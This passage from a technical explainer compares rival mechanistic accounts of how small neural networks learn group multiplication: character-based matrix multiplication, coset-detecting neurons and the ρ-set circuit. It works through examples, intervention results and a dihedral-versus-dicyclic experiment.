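| $x$: 5→1 (−4) | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | **0** |

The sum is zero in the five cells on the table's diagonal, which are exactly the cells where $xy$ sends 5 to 1. Each cell stands for 24 × 24 = 576 input pairs, so the diagonal covers 2,880 of the 14,400 pairs.

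The ReLU leaves the ten positive sums unchanged and sets the ten negative ones to zero. If the neuron's output is positive, the product doesn't send 5 to 1, but an output of zero isn't enough to tell whether it does. The neuron outputs zero in 15 of the 25 cases, and the product sends 5 to 1 in only five of those.

In the running example, $x$ swaps 1 and 2 and $y$ swaps 2 and 3. $x$ sends 2 to 1 and contributes +2, while $y$ leaves 5 in place and contributes +4. The neuron outputs 6, correctly ruling out that $xy$ sends 5 to 1. But if $x$ and $y$ both swap 1 and 5, their product is the identity, which doesn't send 5 to 1 either, yet the contributions sum to −8 and the neuron outputs 0.

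A second neuron with all the signs reversed covers the ten missing cases. If $s$ is the sum in the table, the two neurons together give

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) = |s|,$$

which is zero on the diagonal and positive everywhere else. The sign circuit uses the same trick. In the trained networks the neurons need not come in exact mirror pairs. Stander and colleagues found between one and fifteen neurons for each coset, typically about four. These neurons assign different values to the cosets, so when one neuron misses a case, another usually catches it.

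### How 25 detectors identify a permutation

Each choice of $i$ and $j$ has its own detector, which tests whether $xy$ sends $j$ to $i$. That makes 25 detectors for S5, or 50 neurons if each detector is a mirrored pair. These fit easily into a hidden layer of 128 neurons, whereas multiplying the standard matrices by the methods that Chughtai and colleagues suggested would take about 200 neurons or more.

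For the product in the running example, the detectors for 1→2, 2→3, 3→1, 4→4 and 5→5 are inactive, and the other twenty are active. The inactive detectors together specify where the product sends every object, so no other permutation produces the same pattern.

A linear unembedding can turn this pattern into scores by having each detector lower the score of every candidate $z$ that sends $j$ to $i$, in proportion to the detector's output. The right answer's score is not lowered, because all five of its detectors output zero. Any wrong answer differs from $xy$ on at least two objects, so at least two active detectors lower its score.

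Stander and colleagues report that the trained unembeddings do almost exactly this. The output weights of neurons that detect the same coset have an average correlation of 0.81, compared with −0.002 for neurons that share only a type of subgroup.

The construction can use the cosets of any subgroup $H$ in place of the five objects. Multiplication by an element of S5 permutes these cosets, and a neuron can detect whether the product sends one particular coset to another. With enough neurons, a network can solve the task using the cosets of any single non-trivial subgroup other than A5 and S5 itself. In practice, every model had at least a few neurons for the subgroups that fix one object. Many models mixed several kinds of subgroup, and some kinds had only one or two neurons.

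### What the account leaves open

In the running example, the mirrored pair outputs 2, 4, 6 or 8 when it is active, and these sizes affect the scores. A wrong candidate that differs from $xy$ only by exchanging the destinations of 2 and 3 loses 4 points, while one that exchanges the destinations of 3 and 5 loses 12. This does not fit Stander and colleagues' description of the neurons as switches, for which only the difference between zero and non-zero matters.

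With less favourable values, the detector would barely work. Suppose the left input contributed 4, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −4, and the right input contributed their negatives. The sum would still be zero exactly when the product sends 5 to 1, so this neuron would fit the description just as well. But in six of the twenty other cases, the detector's output would be at most 0.2, which a little noise elsewhere in the network could hide.

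Wu and colleagues object more generally that many choices of weights cancel in the right cases, and the coset account doesn't establish that a trained network has learned good ones. They object similarly about the output weights, which only have to be lower inside the coset than outside it. They add that the account omits the output bias, which they found to be large in practice. They worked out extra conditions under which the account would guarantee perfect accuracy, but their trained networks didn't match these conditions closely, and this mismatch later undermined their attempt to turn the account into a proof.

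These objections concern how the network combines its neurons. Wu and colleagues accept the account's initial observation that single neurons take nearly constant values on cosets.

### How the pattern came to light

Stander and colleagues weren't initially looking for cosets. They had used the group Fourier transform to confirm that individual neurons each concentrate on a single irrep, but this didn't suggest a mechanism to them. After many failed attempts to find one, they plotted the inputs to individual neurons' ReLUs and noticed that, for one neuron in an S5 model, these inputs took only a few distinct values.

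The values matched the cosets of a subgroup called the Frobenius group of order 20, or F20. If the five objects are numbered from 0 to 4, F20 consists of the permutations that send each object $t$ to $mt + c$ modulo 5, where $m$ is an integer from 1 to 4 and $c$ is an integer from 0 to 4. That gives 4 × 5 = 20 permutations, and S5 splits into six cosets of 20.

They measured how closely a function $f$ on the group follows the cosets of a subgroup $H$ with a ratio of variances:

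$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \mathrm{Var}[f|_{gH}]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}$$

The numerator is the sum of the variances of $f$ within each coset. If $f$ is constant on every coset, $C_H(f) = 0$. If $f$ is unrelated to the cosets, its variance within each one is about as large as its overall variance, so $C_H(f)$ is close to the number of cosets. For F20, $C_H(f)$ would then be about 6.

The left input of the F20 neuron moved from one situation to the other during training:

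| Training step | Overall variance | $C_H$ for F20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.23 | 2.96 |
| 130,000 | 9.06 | below 0.00001 |

At step 100,000, one coset already stood out with strongly negative values, but the values within the others were spread out. About half of the variance lay within cosets at that point (2.96 divided by the six cosets). By step 130,000 almost none did, and the distribution changed little afterwards. In a typical model, the median concentration over all neurons also changed quickly as the validation loss became small.

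### The search through all subgroups

One neuron's result could be a coincidence, so Stander and colleagues checked the rest. S5 has only 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so they could compute $C_H$ for every subgroup and pick the one with the lowest value for each neuron. Across their 128 models on S5 and 100 models on S6, that value was below 1 for 99.2% of the neurons.

The threshold is 1 because the whole group, which counts as a subgroup with a single coset, always scores exactly 1. A neuron therefore passes only if some smaller subgroup scores lower. (The subgroup that contains only the identity is excluded because its cosets have one member each, so it always scores 0.) For a subgroup with $k$ cosets, a score below 1 means that the cosets account for more than $1 - 1/k$ of the variance. This bound is 80% for $H_5$ and about 83% for F20, but only 50% for A5. So the 99.2% shows that nearly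 all neurons follow cosets to a large extent, but not that they all do so as cleanly as the F20 neuron.

The neurons' concentration on single irreps does not by itself explain the result either. Random weighted combinations of the 16 entries of the standard matrices have an average $C_H$ of at least 2 for every subgroup between the identity and the whole group, so the trained neurons must use special combinations.

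Wu and colleagues checked the observation on their own networks with a stricter measure. They averaged the variances within cosets instead of adding them, which keeps the result between 0 and 1, and looked for subgroups for which it fell below 0.01. They report that every model they examined is coset-concentrated. Since they disagree with Stander and colleagues about the mechanism, their result is good evidence that the pattern in the weights is real.

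### Removing neurons

Stander and colleagues also tested whether the networks depend on these neurons. When they removed everything outside the coset circuits, 126 of the 128 S5 models performed as before.

In another version of the paper they give average accuracies for a pair of ablations, one of which keeps a chosen set of neurons and removes the rest, while the other does the opposite:

| | S5 (107 runs) | S6 (24 runs) |
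|---|---|---|
| keep only the chosen neurons | 98.2% | 100% |
| remove the chosen neurons | 8% | 4% |

The experiment is good evidence that the chosen neurons compute the answer, but it can't help to decide whether they track cosets or multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues chose the neurons for having more than 90% of their concentration on a single irrep, without using $C_H$. Under GCR, too, these neurons compute the answer, so it predicts the same collapse when they are missing.

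### Interventions on the mechanism

Stander and colleagues write that they became confident in their account only after running causal interventions, in which they altered parts of the trained S5 networks and compared the effects with what they would expect from the coset circuit. The effects matched, but this is evidence for the coset circuit only if a network with a different mechanism would have responded differently.

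Wu and colleagues tested this by repeating the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. These networks cannot be tracking cosets. The size of a subgroup divides the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups of the cyclic group C53 are the whole group and the identity alone.

| Intervention | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | C53 accuracy | C53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
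| swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| flip both signs | 100% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| flip the left sign only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| flip the right sign only | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| replace ReLU by absolute value | 100% | $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| noise with mean 0, spread 0.1 | 99.99% | $2.96 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
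| noise with mean 0, spread 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| noise with mean 1, spread 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| noise with mean −1, spread 1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

Wu and colleagues trained their networks for fewer steps, so the losses start out higher. But every change that ruins the S5 networks also ruins the C53 networks, and every change that helps one set helps the other.

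**Swapping the embeddings.** Exchanging the left and right embeddings reduces the S5 networks to roughly the level of guessing. This is expected on the coset account, where the left embedding stores membership in right cosets and the right embedding stores membership in left cosets. But the swap also sends each embedding through the half of the linear layer that training fitted to the other, which scrambles the input to the neurons whatever they compute. The C53 networks fail too, even though the order of the inputs doesn't matter in addition.

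**Flipping signs.** Reversing the sign of the left contributions in the example neuron makes the sum zero when the two objects' numbers add up to 6, rather than when the objects match. In four of those five cases, the objects don't match. The detectors then rule out right answers, and the loss is about 22, far worse than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly. Reversing both contributions only changes the sign of every entry in the 25-case table, so the two neurons of a mirrored pair swap roles. The relative sign of the two inputs therefore matters, as it does in the C53 networks.

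On the coset account, a single ReLU neuron misses about half of the cases in which it should fire, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value fixes this. The loss should therefore fall, and it does. Stander and colleagues report a drop to about half the original loss in their text, but their table shows a fall by a factor of about five million.

The figure in the table is the more plausible one, given an explanation that Wu and colleagues offer for the improvement. Any number $s$ satisfies

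$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}|s|$$

In the circuit that Wu and colleagues propose, the $\tfrac{1}{2}s$ terms cancel when the unembedding sums the neurons, leaving only the $\tfrac{1}{2}|s|$ terms. Replacing ReLU by $|s|$ therefore approximately doubles the scores. If a network is already almost certain of the right answer, doubling the gaps between the scores roughly squares the loss. The square of $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ is $3.9 \times 10^{-12}$, and the result is smaller still if several wrong answers contribute to the loss. This matches the order of magnitude in the table and is far smaller than half the original loss.

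This also explains why the double flip is harmless. If the scores depend only on $|s|$, changing $s$ to $-s$ in every neuron doesn't change them. So the double flip and the absolute value both test whether the linear halves of the ReLUs cancel. These halves do cancel in mirrored coset detectors. But they never combine $x$ with $y$, so they don't help find $xy$ in any group, and a network can cancel them without using cosets.

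**Adding noise.** Stander and colleagues found that noise does more damage when it pushes the activations up on average than when it pushes them down. They take this as a sign that the circuit uses zero as the threshold for coset membership. But the ReLU itself produces this kind of asymmetry, because an upward push can switch on inactive neurons, while a downward push leaves them at zero. The C53 networks show the asymmetry even more strongly, with an accuracy of 49.8% after the upward push and 83.2% after the downward one.

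Wu and colleagues conclude that the interventions yield no evidence against the coset account but no strong evidence for it either. The interventions could have refuted the account, for instance if flipping both signs had ruined the S5 networks. But those in the table can't support it over its rivals, because they swap, flip, rectify or blur the neurons without regard to where the boundaries between cosets lie. One could instead replace each neuron's input weights by their averages over the cosets it supposedly tracks, and compare the damage with that from averaging over other blocks of the same size.

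## Why does the same evidence fit both explanations?

Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network as Chughtai and colleagues and arrived at a different algorithm, so they had to account for the evidence behind GCR. They thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. They sort the 2023 evidence into four items:

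| 2023 evidence | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The scores correlate with characters | accept the finding, reject the inference | counting cosets gives the same correlation |
| The embeddings and unembedding are look-up tables for matrices | could not reproduce it, except for the sign irrep | the weights fall on single irreps because they follow cosets |
| The hidden neurons multiply the matrices | could not reproduce it, except for the sign irrep | they found no sign of multiplication |
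| Ablations damage the network | accept it | the same neurons matter on both accounts |

They give no measurements for the two pieces of evidence they could not reproduce, so it is hard to tell what they looked for. But short derivations show how much of this evidence a coset circuit would produce anyway.

### Counting cosets gives the standard character

Take the 25 cosets of the form "all permutations that send $j$ to $i$". The product $xy$ lies in five of them, one for each object $j$, and so does every candidate $z$. They share the coset for $j$ exactly when they send $j$ to the same place. The number of cosets that contain both is therefore the number of objects on which $xy$ and $z$ agree, which is the standard character plus 1:

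$$\#\{\text{cosets containing both } xy \text{ and } z\} = \#\{j : xy(j) = z(j)\} = \chi(xyz^{-1}) + 1$$

A network that gives $z$ one point for each shared coset produces the scores GCR predicts, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The same counting works for any subgroup $H$. Multiplication by a group element permutes the $k$ cosets of $H$, and there are $k^2$ sets of the form "all elements that send coset $j$ to coset $i$". The number of these sets that contain both $xy$ and $z$ is the trace of a $k \times k$ permutation matrix, so it is a sum of irrep characters. For F20, which has six cosets, this trace is 1 plus the character of one of the five-dimensional irreps.

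The detectors in the worked example don't count with equal weight, however, since an active mirrored pair outputs between 2 and 8. If all 25 detectors use the example's values, each candidate $z$ loses $2D$ points, where

$$D = \sum_m |w(m) - m|, \qquad w = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$$

The permutations $w$ and $xyz^{-1}$ fix the same number of objects. Over all 120 choices of $w$, this number has variance 1, $D$ has variance 7.6, and their covariance is −2. The standard character therefore explains 4/7.6, or about 53%, of the variance in the scores.

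In the four S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues, the characters explained 39%, 59%, 60% and 85%. The comparison is rough because trained networks use other values and also have sign neurons, but a coset circuit with unequal detectors produces about the observed amount of agreement with the characters.

### A coset detector computes one entry of a matrix product

The two accounts are closer than a correlation between scores suggests. Let $P(g)$ be the 5 × 5 permutation matrix of $g$, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if $g$ sends $j$ to $i$. By the usual rule for multiplying matrices,

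$$P(xy)_{ij} = \sum_k P(x)_{ik}\,P(y)_{kj}$$

Exactly one object $k$ satisfies $x(k) = i$, and $y$ sends $j$ to exactly one object. The sum is 1 if these two objects are the same and 0 otherwise. A coset detector makes the same comparison, so a perfect on/off detector for "$xy$ sends 5 to 1" computes one entry of the matrix product. A full set of 25 detectors computes the whole matrix by comparing objects instead of multiplying and adding numbers.

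Removing the trivial part of $P$ leaves the standard irrep, so a hidden layer of such detectors contains every entry of $\rho(xy)$. This explains how Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrices from the hidden layer, and why the network failed when they deleted them. In both accounts the hidden layer contains this information, but the accounts differ on how the ReLUs produce it.

Whether the embeddings contain a full look-up table depends on which left values the detectors use, which the coset account does not specify. Suppose the detectors for all five destinations use the left values from the worked example (4, 2, 0, −2 and −4). The five resulting functions of $x$ always sum to zero, so they span only four dimensions, which is too few to recover all 16 entries of $\rho(x)$. If different detectors use different values, the functions can span all 16 dimensions.

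Chughtai and colleagues found all 16 dimensions in their main model. Stander and colleagues may have trained networks that use fewer, or they may have expected a more literal table in which single neurons hold single matrix entries. Measuring the rank of the embeddings in Stander and colleagues' networks would distinguish these possibilities.

### Why coset neurons use few irreps

A second link explains why neurons that follow cosets look so orderly under the group Fourier transform. Suppose a function $f$ is constant on the left cosets of $H_5$. Its value then depends only on where $g$ sends 5, so there are five numbers $c_1, \dots, c_5$ with

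$$f(g) = \sum_i c_i\,P(g)_{i5}$$

$f$ is a weighted sum of entries of the permutation matrix, which contains only the trivial and standard irreps. So $f$ is a constant plus a linear combination of entries of the matrices of the standard irrep, and its components in the other five irreps are zero.

For a general subgroup $H$, one can group the terms of the Fourier transform by coset:

$$\hat f(\rho) = \sum_{gH} f(g)\,\rho(g)\Big[\sum_{h \in H}\rho(h)\Big]$$

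Multiplying the bracket by $\rho(h)$, for any $h$ in $H$, only reorders its terms. The bracket therefore turns every vector into one that $H$ leaves fixed. If $\rho$ has no such vector apart from zero, the bracket is the zero matrix and $f$ has no component in $\rho$. The irreps that do have a fixed vector are exactly those that occur when the group permutes the cosets of $H$. For S5, some of the cases that Wu and colleagues list are:

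| Subgroup | Number of cosets | Irreps that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| A5, the even permutations | 2 | trivial, sign |
| $H_5$, which leaves 5 in place | 5 | trivial, standard |
| F20 | 6 | trivial, one five-dimensional |
| A4, the even permutations in $H_5$ | 10 | trivial, sign, standard, standard times sign |
| D10, the symmetries of a pentagon | 12 | trivial, sign, both five-dimensional |

Stander and colleagues conclude that the neurons concentrate on irreps because they concentrate on cosets. Wu and colleagues reply that this is only a partial explanation. The trivial irrep appears in every row of the table, but the trained neurons don't concentrate on it.

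In the worked example, adding 1 to each of the neuron's five left values and subtracting 1 from each of its five right values leaves all 25 sums unchanged. The neuron behaves exactly as before, but both of its input functions now have a trivial component. The coset account doesn't explain why training would produce the original values rather than the shifted ones. Weight decay might, because shifting the values so that they average zero minimizes the sum of their squares.

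That wouldn't explain the last two rows of the table, where the cosets allow several non-trivial irreps. Stander and colleagues found that coset neurons still settle on one. They observe that the values on the cosets make the other irreps cancel, but say they can't explain why. They guess it may be related to training's tendency to widen the gap between right and wrong answers.

GCR, by contrast, predicts that neurons stay within one irrep but doesn't explain why they would be constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues give the example of the standard character, which belongs to a single irrep but reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it can't be constant on the cosets of any non-trivial subgroup. Each account therefore leaves out a regularity that the other describes, and Wu and colleagues later showed that the two regularities together define a third.

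### The case against GCR

Stander and colleagues also present evidence that, in their view, GCR can't explain. The strongest is the concentration on cosets. Random combinations of matrix entries from the standard irrep don't have this property, so the neurons' use of that irrep isn't enough to explain it. GCR is therefore incomplete, but a version that specified the right combinations could still be true.

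They argue further that the two accounts can't be equivalent because groups have far more subgroups than irreps:

| | S5 | S6 | S8 | S10 | S12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups | 156 | 1,455 | 151,221 | 29,594,446 | 10,594,925,360 |
| Irreps | 7 | 11 | 22 | 42 | 77 |

For large $n$, the number of subgroups of $S_n$ grows at least as fast as roughly $2^{n^2/16}$, while the number of irreps grows only like $e^{\pi\sqrt{2n/3}}/(4n\sqrt{3})$. Subgroups and irreps therefore don't correspond one to one, but this is a fact about groups that holds whatever the networks do. Counting every subgroup separately also exaggerates the difference for $S_5$, because many of its 156 subgroups are relabelled copies of each other. If we count each set of copies once and leave out the whole group and the identity alone, 17 remain.

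In some runs, the neurons that follow the cosets of D10 concentrate on one of the two five-dimensional irreps, and in other runs on the other. Stander and colleagues argue that GCR would count these as different circuits even though they behave identically.

Their own lemma suggests that the behaviour is different. D10 is half of F20, and each five-dimensional irrep occurs once in D10's action on its cosets, so D10 fixes a single direction in each. In one of these irreps, F20 fixes the same direction. A D10 neuron in that irrep is therefore constant on the six larger cosets of F20, which makes it an F20 neuron under another name. (Such a neuron has $C_H = 0$ for both subgroups, so small errors could decide which one the search picks.)

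Multiplying this irrep by the sign gives the other five-dimensional irrep, so a D10 neuron in the other irrep takes opposite values on the even and odd halves of each F20 coset. The two kinds of neuron respond to different properties of a permutation. Both are labelled "D10", but they can be distinguished by their irreps.

Stander and colleagues also cite the correlations between neurons' output weights, which average 81.4% among neurons for the same coset but −0.2% among neurons whose subgroups are in the same conjugacy class. They conclude that the network uses neurons for the same coset together but neurons for the same irrep separately, because neurons in the same class often share an irrep.

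GCR is consistent with both numbers. In its scoring step, a neuron's output weights match the combination of entries of $\rho(xy)$ that the neuron carries. Neurons with the same combination should therefore have similar output weights, and those with unrelated combinations should have an average correlation near zero. Both explanations thus predict a value like −0.2%. The 81.4% is further evidence that neurons come in groups, one for each coset. GCR didn't predict this grouping but doesn't rule it out.

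Although the correlations for the same coset average 0.814, some pairs of neurons for the same coset must push the scores in opposite directions. The correlations have a standard deviation of 0.445, but with that average it could be at most 0.39 if they all lay between 0 and 1.

The networks that add modulo 53 also have a lower loss under the absolute value, a property that Stander and colleagues consider strange and say GCR does not predict.

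### Two groups with the same characters

In 2026, Brook posted an experiment on the forum LessWrong that aimed to distinguish the two explanations. The evidence from the scores relies on characters, so Brook chose two different groups with the same character table, which means their irreps have the same characters.

The dihedral group of order 104 consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon. The dicyclic group of order 104 has the same 52 rotations, but each of its other 52 elements gives the half-turn when applied twice, whereas a reflection applied twice gives the identity. The dicyclic group also has quaternionic irreps, which the dihedral group lacks. The characters of these irreps are real, but no choice of basis makes all their 2 × 2 matrices real.

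| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional irreps | 4 | 4 |
| Two-dimensional irreps | 25 real | 12 real, 13 quaternionic |
| Subgroups of order two | 53 | 1 |
| Runs that generalised | 129 of 138 | 112 of 138 |
| Average epochs needed | about 22,000 | about 40,000 |
| Matrix-versus-trace gap | 0.063 | 0.038 |

Brook trained one-layer transformers on 40% of each multiplication table, using 138 random seeds per group. Each seed fixed the starting weights and the choice of training pairs. For 105 of the seeds, the networks for both groups generalised, and Brook compared the two trained networks from each of those seeds.

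Brook trained linear classifiers to read from a network's activations which coset of a subgroup contains the product. The classifiers often reached 100% accuracy, but a reference built only from the four or five irreps that the network mainly uses did at least as well on average, for both the dihedral and the dicyclic group. Brook concludes that this rules out a "coset advantage". *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, an earlier write-up by the same author, used 27 matched seeds and put the average difference at −0.055 for the dihedral group and −0.044 for the dicyclic group.

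This test probably couldn't have detected a coset circuit. Suppose a network for S5 consisted only of detectors for where each object goes. Its weights would lie in the standard irrep, so the reference would include the standard matrices, which determine where every object goes. The reference would score 100%, and the difference would be zero or less, even though the network only tracked cosets. The result shows that the learned irreps contain the coset information, which we would already expect from the lemma.

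Another problem is that Brook tested only normal subgroups, whereas the main coset circuit in S5 uses subgroups such as $H_5$, which aren't normal. A group's character table also determines its normal subgroups. Both groups have seven normal subgroups besides the whole group and the trivial subgroup, so the test covered subgroups that the two groups have in common. It left out the 52 subgroups generated by single reflections, which aren't normal and exist only in the dihedral group.

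The matrix-versus-trace gap measures how much better all the entries of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$ predict the network's scores than its trace alone does. The gap was larger for the dihedral group on 70 of the 105 seeds, with a p-value of 0.0019. Brook had expected the opposite and has no explanation for the result. The result is also no longer significant without the ten largest dihedral values, so it depends on a few runs.

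The earlier write-up reported averages of 0.074 and 0.055 with a p-value of 0.25. Stefanou called this "a real null, not an underpowered one", but the larger sample reversed that conclusion.

GCR uses the character of $xyz^{-1}$, which is enough to pick out the right answer. Brook's claim that any network that generalises must use matrix structure beyond the character is true for the character of $xy$, which is the same for all elements of a conjugacy class, but not for the character of $xyz^{-1}$. Exact GCR would therefore have a gap of zero, as would exact coset counting. The gap measures a small departure from both, so it is hard to treat its size as evidence for either.

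Networks took about twice as long to learn the dicyclic group, which is the clearest difference between the two groups. Of the 26 dicyclic runs that failed, 17 only memorised the training pairs. In the successful dicyclic runs, the quaternionic irreps formed no earlier than the real ones on 94 of 105 seeds, with a median delay of about 10,500 epochs. Neither explanation covers training time. In a preliminary check with networks four times as wide and only four seeds per group, the two groups took about equally long to learn.

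Brook calls this a first project in mechanistic interpretability and acknowledges most of its limits. It covers one pair of groups. The measurements on trained networks are correlational, and Brook doesn't claim to have shown that the networks multiply matrices. The main results also appeared in a fully connected network with one hidden layer, the type that Stander and colleagues studied. In that network, the dihedral group's coset difference was +0.019, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

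### A test that the dicyclic group makes possible

Brook wanted to delete the part of a network's representation that no coset of a normal subgroup can express, and see whether the network still worked. This was impossible in a network of width 64, because the directions that carry coset information filled the whole space. The link between cosets and irreps gives a simpler test that requires no deletion.

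In the dicyclic group, the half-turn $u$ is the only element of order two. It reverses every vector in the 13 quaternionic irreps and acts as the identity in all the others. A network has to distinguish each element $g$ from $gu$, so it needs at least one quaternionic irrep to solve the task.

Any subgroup of even size contains an element of order two, which must be $u$, so the subgroup fixes only the zero vector in each quaternionic irrep. The only other non-trivial subgroup has size 13, and it fixes nonzero vectors in just one of these irreps. By the lemma, a function with any component in the remaining 12 can't be constant on the cosets of any non-trivial subgroup.

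If the trained networks use any of those 12 irreps, the weights involved can't be tracking cosets. Brook found that successful dicyclic networks concentrate weight in quaternionic irreps, but reported all 13 together. Reporting the one that cosets allow separately from the other 12 would show whether these networks could be tracking cosets.

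## What do the neurons compute together?

GCR and the coset account describe single neurons well, but neither adequately explains how the neurons' outputs add up to a correct answer. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, another version of the paper by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), gives a formula for the whole sum. In the circuit it describes, each neuron uses a single irrep and follows cosets, as in the two earlier accounts. The paper adds a rule for which neurons a network needs and how their weights must match.

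### Vectors that a group permutes

The group S4 has a three-dimensional irrep whose 24 matrices are the rotations and reflections that map a regular tetrahedron onto itself. These matrices send most vectors to 24 different places, but they only permute the four vectors from the centre to the corners. Wu and colleagues call a finite set of vectors a ρ-set if an irrep $\rho$ permutes them in this way.

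| Group | Irrep | ρ-set | Number of vectors | Elements that fix a given vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 (24 elements) | three-dimensional standard | corners of a tetrahedron | 4 | 6 |
| A5 (60 elements) | three-dimensional | corners of an icosahedron | 12 | 5 |
| S5 (120 elements) | four-dimensional standard | five evenly spaced vectors | 5 | 24 |

The elements that leave a vector $b$ unchanged form a subgroup, the stabilizer of $b$. The stabilizer of the fifth S5 vector is $H_5$. If $h$ is in the stabilizer, then $\rho(gh)b = \rho(g)\rho(h)b = \rho(g)b$, so all members of a left coset send $b$ to the same vector. Each of these ρ-sets therefore has one vector for each left coset of the stabilizer.

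An irrep has many ρ-sets. The rotations in A5 also permute the icosahedron's 20 face centres and 30 edge midpoints. Applying all of an irrep's matrices to any one vector produces a ρ-set. So finding a ρ-set in a network is meaningful only if the set is smaller than the group, which requires a stabilizer that contains more than the identity.

### The weights of one neuron

A ρ-set circuit uses one irrep $\rho$, one ρ-set and one fixed vector $a$. Each neuron belongs to an ordered pair of vectors $b, b'$ from the ρ-set, and $b$ and $b'$ can be the same vector. Up to scale, its three functions are

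$$w_l(x) = b^\top\rho(x)\,a, \qquad w_r(y) = -a^\top\rho(y)\,b', \qquad w_u(z) = -b^\top\rho(z)\,b'$$

For S5, each of these expressions reduces to looking up one of five numbers. Call the five vectors $b_1, \dots, b_5$, so that $\rho(g)$ sends $b_i$ to $b_{g(i)}$, and let $a_i$ be the dot product of $a$ and $b_i$. In the neuron for the pair $(b_i, b_j)$, the left input contributes $a_k$, where $x$ sends object $k$ to $i$, and the right input contributes $-a_m$, where $y$ sends $j$ to object $m$. If $k = m$, the contributions cancel, and $xy$ sends $j$ to $i$.

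Stander and colleagues' example neuron is of this kind, with $b = b_1$, $b' = b_5$ and $(a_1, \dots, a_5) = (4, 2, 0, -2, -4)$. It detects whether $xy$ sends 5 to 1. The formula also fixes its output weights, which are −4/5 for every candidate $z$ that sends 5 to 1 and +1/5 for all the others. The coset account requires only that the weight be lower for candidates that send 5 to 1 than for the others.

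A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair, so the five vectors of S5 need 25 neurons and the icosahedron needs 144. Trained networks often use several neurons for the same pair, but their combined strength is about the same for every pair.

### Adding up all the pairs

The circuit's score for $z$ is the sum of all these neurons' contributions:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\big]$$

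The inputs appear inside the ReLU, which makes the sum look hard to simplify. But the matrices only permute the ρ-set, so one can relabel its vectors without changing the sum. Wu and colleagues replace $b$ by $\rho(x)b$ and $b'$ by $\rho(y^{-1})b'$. The matrices are orthogonal, so $\rho(x)$ cancels in the first term inside the ReLU and $\rho(y)$ cancels in the second. Both reappear in the output weights:

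$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top\rho(g)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top(b - b')\big], \qquad g = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$$

We can see the same thing in S5 without matrices. The neuron for $(b_i, b_j)$ receives $a_k - a_m$, and as $i$ and $j$ run through all 25 combinations, so do $k$ and $m$. So the 25 neurons receive the same 25 numbers for every input pair, and the inputs only determine which neuron receives which.

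Rearranging the definition of $g$ gives $z = xgy$, so $g$ is the permutation you insert between $x$ and $y$ to get $z$ instead of $xy$. When $z = xy$, the right answer, $g$ is the identity.

A network is **bi-equivariant** if the score depends only on $g$. Replacing $x$ with $hx$, for any group element $h$, then moves the score of $z$ to $hz$, and replacing $y$ with $yh$ moves it to $zh$. Every input pair therefore gives the same 120 scores in a different order, so an exactly bi-equivariant network that is right on one pair is right on all 14,400. The architecture does not force the network to be bi-equivariant.

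Wu and colleagues report that trained networks are approximately bi-equivariant. They measure this by comparing the spread of the right answer's score with its average across all input pairs with the same product. This test is narrow because the scores of wrong answers could vary while the right answer's score stays constant. Bi-equivariance also isn't evidence for the ρ-set circuit over exact GCR, because both have it. For exact GCR, this follows because $xyz^{-1}$ is conjugate to $g^{-1}$, so $\chi(xyz^{-1}) = \chi(g)$ for a real irrep.

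### Why single ReLUs are enough

Pairing each coset neuron with its mirror image takes 50 neurons for S5. The ρ-set circuit needs only 25 because the linear terms, the $\tfrac12 s$ in $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) = \tfrac12 s + \tfrac12|s|$, cancel in the sum.

Every matrix of the irrep permutes the ρ-set, so it leaves the sum of the set's vectors unchanged. In a non-trivial irrep, only the zero vector is left unchanged by all the matrices, so the vectors sum to zero. Each term in the $\tfrac12 s$ parts contains either $a^\top b$ or $a^\top b'$, and summing first over whichever of $b$ and $b'$ is absent from that product gives zero. Only the $\tfrac12|s|$ parts remain, as if every neuron had a mirror image.

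For the sign irrep, the ρ-set is $\{+1, -1\}$, and the formula gives the four-neuron sign circuit that Chughtai and colleagues had already found. In the networks of Wu and colleagues, the circuit's two halves can have different strengths, $c_+$ for $|s+t|$ and $c_-$ for $|s-t|$, and an output bias of $(c_- - c_+)\,\mathrm{sgn}(z)$ compensates for the difference.

### A calculation for S5

Wu and colleagues state their formula for a general ρ-set. For the five vectors of S5, one can calculate the scores by hand. The dot product of $b_i$ with itself is 4/5, and with any other $b_j$ it is −1/5. Substituting these values gives

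$$f = \frac{S}{5} - \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big|a_{g(j)} - a_j\big|,$$

where $S$ is the sum of $|a_i - a_j|$ over the ten unordered pairs. If the five numbers $a_i$ are marks on a ruler, then $g$ moves each object from one mark to another. The penalty is half the total distance the objects move.

If $(a_1, \dots, a_5) = (2, 1, 0, -1, -2)$, which is half of the example neuron's values, then $S = 20$ and the right answer scores 4.

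| $g = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ | Standard character | Score |
|---|---|---|
| identity (right answer) | 4 | **4** |
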